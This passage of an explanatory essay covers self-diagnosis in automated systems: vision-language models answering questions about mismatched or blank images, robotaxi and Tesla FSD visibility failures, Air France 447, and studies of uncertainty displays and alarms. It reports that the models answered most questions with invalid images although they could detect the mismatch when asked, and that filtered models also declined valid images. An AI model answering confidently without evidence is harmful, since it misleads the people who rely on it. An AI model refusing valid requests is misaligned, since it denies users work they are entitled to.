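2. At each layer, CLIP compares the question with small patches of the image, and the method averages the similarity of the ten closest patches.
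3. The method combines four measurements into a score.
4. If the score is below a threshold, the system declines to answer.

The score is

0.50 f + 0.25 l + 0.15 g + 0.10 s

where f is the similarity between the question and the whole image, l is the average patch similarity in the later layers, g is how much that exceeds the average in the earlier layers, and s is the trend from layer to layer. The idea is that a relevant image should match the question more and more closely as CLIP processes it.

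The test had 19,004 samples from ten sets of questions. A quarter had the right image, and the rest had a wrong image of the same kind, a wrong image of another kind, or a black image. Miah and colleagues define the mirage rate as the share of all samples in which the system answered despite an invalid image, so it can't exceed 75%. Across 14 models the rate was between 57.3% and 75.0%, which means the models answered between 76% and 100% of the questions with invalid images. The outside check reduced the rate to 7.5%, or 10% of those questions.

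The check probably rejected many valid images. It sorted 83.5% of the samples correctly into matching, mismatched and blank. Of the remaining 16.5%, 7.5 percentage points were invalid images that it accepted. Most of the other 9 points were probably valid images that it rejected, because blank images rarely caused errors. Only a quarter of the samples had valid images, so the check may have rejected up to 36% of them.

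The researchers also asked each model whether the image matched the question, and combined all these signals into one detector. The table shows the share of invalid images that went undetected.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Model judges the match | Outside check | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% | 10% | 8% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 16% | 10% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% | 10% | 9% |
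| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98% | 13% | 10% | 9% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 100% | 79% | 10% | 8% |

Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B sorted 87% to 89% of the samples correctly, more than the outside check did. So a capable model can often detect a wrong image when the prompt asks about it, but it doesn't use that ability when it is only answering the question. The outside check helps weaker models such as Llama 3.2 11B far more.

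Both approaches have trouble detecting a wrong image that comes from the same field as the correct one. The outside check's AUROC was 0.91 for images from another field, 0.74 for images from the same field, and 0.50, no better than chance, on one collection of chest X-rays. Variation among repeated answers was a weak signal for mismatches in general, with an AUROC of 0.61. Miah and colleagues argue that an answer can't recover evidence that the input didn't contain.

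The successful methods all compare the image with another channel, the question. Whether the comparison happens inside or outside the model matters little. But a question about a van gives little evidence of whether glare has hidden one, and an overexposed street scene may still match the question well. The experiment included no such images.

### Smoke at a fire scene

Driverless cars can compare several kinds of sensor. Even so, on 20 June 2026 an empty robotaxi from the US company Zoox, which had several kinds, drove into heavy smoke at an active fire. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which contains Zoox's own account, says there were no cones around the scene. The vehicle braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote operator, and firefighters placed cones.

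Zoox recalled the software on all 105 affected vehicles. According to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), the defect could let a vehicle enter an area of low visibility, which increases the risk that it will crash or get in firefighters' way. Zoox installed new software on 15 July. It reported no injuries and no other similar events.

The filing gives no technical cause, so more than one explanation fits. Smoke can degrade cameras and lidar together, so their agreement may be little evidence that either is right. The tunnel robot that switched from lidar to radar in smoke shows that radar can keep working, but a radar echo from a fire engine isn't enough to identify a fire scene. The sensors may also have recorded the smoke clearly while the software had no category for it, or had a category but no action attached to it. Adding a sensor that smoke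 doesn't affect would help if the smoke had degraded the others, but would do little if the software lacked the category or the action.

Without changing any sensors, Zoox improved how its vehicles detect and respond to smoke, which suggests that the problem was in the software. This doesn't prove that the sensors captured enough information that day, because Zoox also took steps to keep its vehicles away from active fires.

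### When sensors disagree

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, thinks extra kinds of sensor make cars less safe. In August 2025, Uber's chief executive suggested adding lidar to cars because it now cost only $500. Musk replied that "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention," Teslarati reported, and asked "which one wins?" if they disagree with the cameras. He also said Tesla's cars had become safer once the company concentrated on cameras. Tesla had begun removing radar by May 2021, reportedly against its engineers' advice (Electrek, 2025).

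The argument is strong because a fixed rule for settling disagreements always makes something worse. Suppose a camera misses 1% of obstacles and a radar misses 5%, their errors are independent, and their false alarms are as shown below.

| Rule | Obstacles missed | False alarms per million clear scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Use the camera alone | 1% | 100 |
| Use the radar alone | 5% | 1,000 |
| Brake if either detects something | 0.05% | 1,100 |
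| Brake only if both do | 5.95% | 0.1 |

Compared with using the camera alone, braking when either sensor detects an obstacle causes eleven times as many false alarms, and braking only when both detect one misses six times as many obstacles. False alarms are dangerous too, because braking hard on a clear road can cause a rear-end crash. Weighting the sensors wrongly can be even worse, as with the filter that had nearly twice the error of the camera alone when its lidar was fogged. The same problem occurs when an aircraft's navigation system lets a false satellite position override a valid inertial one.

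But taking out the radar removes only the evidence of a camera error, not the error itself. Suppose one scene in 1,000 contains an obstacle. If the camera detects nothing, the chance of an obstacle falls to about 1 in 100,000. If the radar then returns an echo, the chance rises to about 1 in 100. Musk would be right that nearly all such echoes are false and that a car shouldn't brake hard for each one. But the echo has made an obstacle more than 900 times as likely, and the car can slow slightly or wait for the next few frames with little downside.

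The figures also show why "which one wins?" has no general answer. In glare, the camera might miss half of all obstacles, and the same disagreement would then mean a 32% chance of an obstacle, so the car should brake. An extra channel can't make an ideal reasoner less accurate, so Musk's case depends on how far real software falls short of that ideal. A camera-only car doesn't have to weigh different sensors against each other, but it has to recognize glare from the affected images, which Tesla's system didn't always do.

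Companies that use several kinds of sensor draw the opposite conclusion from Musk's. Ten days before his post, *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) reported that Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard engineering at the robotaxi company Waymo, considers lidar and radar important to safety "under all conditions". Flight decks already often compare positions from different sources and alert the crew when they differ, according to an expert quoted by NBAA, the US business-aviation association. An airline crew usually has time to work out which source is wrong, but a car approaching a van may have only two seconds to do so.

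### Data that could settle the dispute

Comparing the crash rates of Tesla and Waymo wouldn't isolate the effect of their sensors, because their cars also drive on different roads with different software, and most Teslas have a person at the wheel. Comparing Tesla's record before and after it removed radar has a similar flaw, since the software changed as well.

A fairer test would run the same recorded drives through two versions of one system, one trained with radar and lidar and one trained without, each tuned as well as possible. For every disagreement, analysts would determine which sensor was right, in what conditions, and what each version would have done. If the camera-only version missed no more obstacles than the other at the same rate of false braking, Musk would be right about that system. Recordings can't show how a different decision would have changed the traffic, so a promising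 result would still need a road trial with safety drivers.

Self-diagnosis in general needs a similar comparison. Researchers could build one detector that receives only the suspect channel and another that also receives the other channels, then test both at the same false-alarm rate on faults that neither met in training. The difference in detection rates would show how much the other channels help with each kind of fault. For vision-language models, the test should include damaged pictures of the right scene as well as blank pictures and pictures of the wrong scene.

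In aviation, much of the data needed to measure a failure rate already exists. Aireon's independent positions can identify spoofed flights regardless of the integrity category they broadcast, unless the shift in position is too small for the check to flag. Counting how often the category stayed normal on these flights, separately for those with and without jamming, would give a failure rate instead of three case studies.

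## What to tell people, and when to stop

Suppose the car driving into the low sun has detected the glare and correctly lowered its confidence. It can show the driver its confidence as a number, name the camera as the problem, sound an alarm or stop driving.

A number such as "62% confident" keeps the most information, and people with more at stake can apply a stricter threshold, but the driver has to look at it and know what the 62% refers to. With a message such as "front camera blinded by the sun", the driver knows what to watch for and anyone combining several sources can discount that one, but they don't know how bad the problem is. An alarm needs no interpretation because the designer has already chosen the threshold. A refusal, in which the system won't switch on or brings the car to a stop, takes the decision away from the driver altogether. The system may also refuse when it doesn't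 need to, as with the vision-language models that learned to decline some valid images along with the bad ones.

### The hand-over rule

Let p be the probability that the system's next action is right. It should hand over control when

(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of handing over

If an error carries a loss of 100 and a hand-over a loss of 5, the system should hand over when its probability of being correct is below 0.95. When it reports 0.97, the expected loss from carrying on is 3, so it carries on. If the true probability is 0.90, the expected loss is 10, and the system should have handed over.

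Miscalibration affects this decision only when it moves p across the threshold. A system that reports 0.80 when the true probability is 0.60 would hand over at either value, so its 20-point error does no harm, while the 7-point error in the first example doubles the loss.

The expected loss from handing over also depends on how much warning the driver gets. Suppose a driver fails to cope 1% of the time with ten seconds' notice and 20% of the time with one second's notice. If each failure counts as a loss of 100, including these failures raises the expected loss from handing over from 5 to 6 with ten seconds' notice, and to 25 with one second's. At p = 0.90, handing over early is better than carrying on, but handing over late is much worse. A system that waits until it is sure it has a problem may therefore hand over too late to help.

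Slowing down is often better than carrying on or handing over to the driver. If slowing down adds a loss of 1 but reduces the loss from an error from 100 to 30, its expected loss at p = 0.90 is 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 4, compared with 5 for an ordinary hand-over and 10 for carrying on. With these losses, the car should carry on when p is above 0.986, slow down when it is between 0.867 and 0.986, and hand over when it is lower. To follow this policy, the system needs a graded confidence, even if the driver never sees it.

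### Tesla's degradation warnings

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it developed a degradation detection system and sent it to new and existing cars. The software was meant to recognize when the cameras can't see properly and warn the driver.

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD was in a fatal crash in reduced visibility. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that the victim was a pedestrian and the car was a 2021 Model Y. Tesla reported the crash to the regulator on 27 June 2024 and started work on an update to the detection system the next day.

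NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in glare, fog or airborne dust. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, including one that was fatal and another that caused an injury. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents.

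The agency found that in the crashes it reviewed, the system either didn't detect the conditions impairing its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records included more crashes of this kind, and in each of them FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla judged that its update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. This is weaker than saying the update would have prevented three, and it suggests the update would have made no difference to the other six. NHTSA has concerns about the updated version as well as the original. In March the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

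The agency can't tell how often the warnings fail from nine crashes among three million cars. It would need to know how many times glare or fog degraded the cameras and how often the driver got a warning in time. The crash count may also be too low, because Tesla said limits in its data and labelling kept it from consistently identifying every such crash.

### The intervals before a crash

The agency's focus has moved from FSD's driving to its warnings. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), the alleged defect was a failure to detect or respond properly to reduced visibility. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, it is a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. The agency asks Tesla for four intervals, for each condition and severity in which FSD disengages:

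1. from when the obscurity first comes into view to when the system recognizes it
2. from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage
3. from first detection to any alert
4. from the alert to disengagement

Small differences in these intervals can decide whether a crash happens. Suppose a car is travelling at 90 km/h, or 25 m a second, and glare hides a stopped van 150 m ahead. If the system takes 2 seconds to recognize the glare and 0.5 to sound an alert, and the driver takes 1.5 to start braking, 50 m remain. Hard braking at 7 m/s² stops the car in 45 m. If recognition takes 1 second longer, only 25 m remain and the car hits the van at about 60 km/h.

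NHTSA also asks which conditions the system can't recognize at all. For those the first interval never ends, so a better alert wouldn't help.

For each crash, the agency wants the number of visibility alerts, the time between the last alert and the crash, and whether each alert was visual, audible or "non-driver facing". The last category matters for the diagnosis because if a car recorded degraded cameras ten seconds before impact but didn't alert the driver, the failure was in its interface rather than its detector.

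The agency asked about the design of each alert, including the confidence threshold that triggers it, its colour, size and loudness, whether the driver can dismiss it, and any studies of human behaviour behind it. It also asked about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The new alert may irritate drivers less, and Tesla may have had evidence that they were ignoring the old one, but the new one is easier to miss while looking at the road. In its 2024 letter, NHTSA had asked how each warning "manages the conveyed confidence of the system", which is close to asking whether the warnings are calibrated.

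It also wants counts of correct detections, false alarms and misses for two versions of the detection software, and the trade-offs Tesla saw when it reduced false braking in poor visibility. Those figures would show whether reducing false braking also made the cars miss more real hazards.

### Tesla's position and the state of the case

Tesla's main technical answer is "direct photon-counting", which it described in an April 2025 earnings call as a breakthrough that eliminates camera degradation in glare. Even if it does, fog and dust can still block or scatter the light from a van before it reaches the camera. The agency has asked Tesla whether the capability would have improved detection in each crash.

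Tesla also tells drivers, in a footnote on its website, that FSD needs active supervision and doesn't make the car autonomous. This implies that drivers should notice fog without being told, but they may not know how much it impairs the cameras, and Tesla has publicly claimed that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". NHTSA suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to intervene.

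Explaining the decision to drop radar, Musk told Electrek's editor that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but that no such radar existed at the time. He wrote that ordinary radar "actually reduces signal/noise". Electrek replies in *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) that high-resolution radar is now widely available. The document in the headline is an internal one that Tesla gave to NHTSA, which considers it particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. Electrek infers that the document shows radar detecting what cameras miss. That is plausible, but the title alone is weak evidence and the contents aren't public.

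Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on alert design, false braking, the individual crashes and the radar document. Answers about the four intervals and the yellow alert were still due on 12 August. No outcome was public by early December 2026. Electrek notes that the agency typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would be by September 2027.

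### Air France 447

Even an early, explicit warning has to make sense to the person who receives it. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air-accident investigator, published its final report in 2012.

The aircraft measured airspeed with three probes of the same type, and ice crystals blocked them while it was cruising at 35,000 feet. The flight computers detected inconsistent speeds, disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust, and switched the flight controls to a mode without the usual stall protection. The displayed speeds were wrong for about a minute at most.

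The crew saw messages that the autopilot and automatic thrust were off and that the controls had lost their protections. They saw no message that the computers had found the speeds inconsistent, which had triggered all the others. The pilots noticed the problem, and one said within seconds that they had lost the speeds, but they never began the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The BEA thought the other messages might have made the problem look more complicated than a loss of speed data.

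The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. The warning depended on a measurement of the wing's angle to the airflow, which the computers treated as invalid whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the measured speed rose above 60 knots and the warning came back. The designers had let the warning go silent when its input was missing, just as it did when the input was safe. The aircraft hit the water a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

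Among the likely reasons the crew didn't follow the procedure, the BEA listed that no display clearly showed the speed inconsistency. It also cited their lack of training in manual flying at high altitude, and recommended a review of how the stall warning behaves at very low measured speeds. A message naming the speed probes might not have saved the flight, since the crew already knew the speeds were wrong, but it would have shown them that the other messages had the same cause.

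The autopilot correctly rejected its speed data. But it handed control to the pilots at night and without warning, so they had to work out what had happened while flying by hand. Holding the existing pitch and thrust would normally have kept the aircraft in steady flight until the probes cleared. This would have served the same purpose as a car slowing down before it requests help.

### Experiments on showing uncertainty

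In 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter published one of the best experiments on displayed confidence, which also dealt with icing. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw its current confidence, continually updated. The pilots who saw the current confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, estimated the aid's accuracy better and were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work.

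Tove Helldin and colleagues tested a similar display on 59 Swedish drivers in 2013. The drivers sat in a simulated self-driving car in snow, and one group saw a continuous indication of how well the car could cope. On average, that group took over faster when necessary. They also trusted the car less but spent more time looking away from the road.

In the same year Johannes Beller and colleagues tested a simple uncertainty symbol in a driving simulator. When the automation failed, drivers who had seen the symbol kept a larger margin before a collision. They also trusted the automation more than drivers who hadn't, the opposite of Helldin's result. Since people responded better with the display in both studies, trust ratings are a poor measure of whether such a display works.

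Displaying uncertainty takes up attention, though. In 2019 Alexander Kunze and colleagues showed drivers uncertainty as a stylized heartbeat and a number while they worked on a visual search task. Drivers who saw the display took over more safely and adjusted how much they watched the road, but their workload rose significantly and they did worse at the search task.

The main difficulty in applying these results to real cars is that a driving simulator's designers decide when the automation will struggle and can make the display match. A real car might show high confidence because it hasn't detected the glare. Helldin's drivers looked away from the road more when they had the display, which is sensible if the display is accurate. If it showed too much confidence, the same habit would leave them looking at their phones while glare blocked the camera's view. A miscalibrated display could then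 be worse than none, but these experiments didn't test that.

### What vehicle rules require

Regulators have written some of this into law, with stricter demands where the driver may stop watching the road. UN Regulation 157, which many countries outside the US apply, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without supervision. The manufacturer must have a strategy for detecting conditions that shorten the sensors' range and compensating for them, for example by slowing the car, preventing the system from switching on or handing control back to the driver. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must bring itself to a safe stop. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins stopping, but it may begin at once after a severe failure.

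Systems that the driver must supervise, as with FSD, come under UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024. They must notify the driver when they detect that they have reached their limits. The regulation doesn't guarantee a comparable ten seconds, since the driver is supposed to be watching already. The notification requirement also doesn't help in a crash where the system detected no limit.

In the US, the federal standard for automatic emergency braking, as adopted in 2024, requires the system to check itself continuously for malfunctions, including those caused only by a blocked sensor, and to light a warning when it finds one. The standard covers only emergency braking. For the rest of a system like FSD, the regulator relies mainly on its power to require recalls for safety defects, so it usually examines the timing of a warning only after crashes. This was true of the Zoox recall, although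 nobody was hurt.

Aviation sets a maximum time to alert in advance, which is six seconds for a precision approach. The US regulator could use Tesla's answers about its four intervals to set a similar limit.

### Too late or too often

Lowering the threshold makes the car warn earlier, but it also causes more false warnings. Suppose dangerous glare occurs in one of every 10,000 ten-second stretches of driving, or about once in 28 hours, and the detector catches 95% of cases.

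| False-alarm rate per stretch | Frequency of false alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.6 an hour | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | One every 2.8 hours | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | One every 28 hours | 49% |

Even the last detector, which is right 99.99% of the time on harmless stretches, gives about as many false alarms as true ones.

People respond less to unreliable alarms, at least in the laboratory. In 1995 James Bliss and colleagues gave participants alarms that were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of participants roughly matched their responses to those rates, for example by answering half of the alarms when half were real. If drivers did the same, they would respond in only 46% of dangerous cases with the last detector in the table (0.95 × 0.49). With a stricter detector that caught 80% of cases, and 90% of whose alarms were real, they would respond in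 72%.

Stephen Dixon and colleagues found in 2007 that false alarms hurt performance more than misses. Their 32 students tracked a target while an imperfect aid monitored a second display. Frequent false alarms made them slower to act on an alarm and less willing to rely on the aid when it was silent. In a review of 20 studies from the same year, Christopher Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid less than about 70% reliable was worse than no aid.

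Professionals may keep responding to true alerts even when many alerts are false. In 2009 Wickens and colleagues examined 495 collision alerts from US air traffic control, of which 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that they ignored true alerts or reacted to them more slowly. The controllers had often acted before the alert. They were already watching the traffic and could check an alert against what they saw, which a driver looking at a phone can't do.

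How much notice drivers need also depends on what they are doing, but an alert immediately before impact is too late for nearly all of them. In a 2013 simulator study, Christian Gold and colleagues interrupted drivers who were using a tablet, either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds decided faster but generally handled the situation worse. In a 2017 study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton let drivers take over without any emergency, which took them from about 2 to 26 seconds.

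In the Tesla case, the complaint about late warnings has the stronger support. The regulator found late or absent alerts in actual crashes, and it hasn't reported any crash in which a driver ignored a timely one. It has also been fairly tolerant of another kind of false alarm, unexpected braking. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the regulator closed that inquiry on the day of its July letter to Tesla, citing a low demonstrated hazard. That decision concerned braking, so it doesn't show that drivers would keep paying attention to frequent false warnings.

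The two complaints conflict most sharply when the car has only one response. At the first sign of glare, when a warning would probably be wrong, a car with several responses can slow down and show a silent message about the camera. It can save the alarm for stronger evidence, and slowing down gives it time to gather that evidence. In 1988, Robert Sorkin and colleagues tested graded alarms that used colours or spoken phrases to indicate how likely a problem was. The alarms helped people divide their attention between two tasks without necessarily adding to their load. Tesla's silent yellow alert could be the first stage of such a system if a louder alert follows while the driver still has time to brake.
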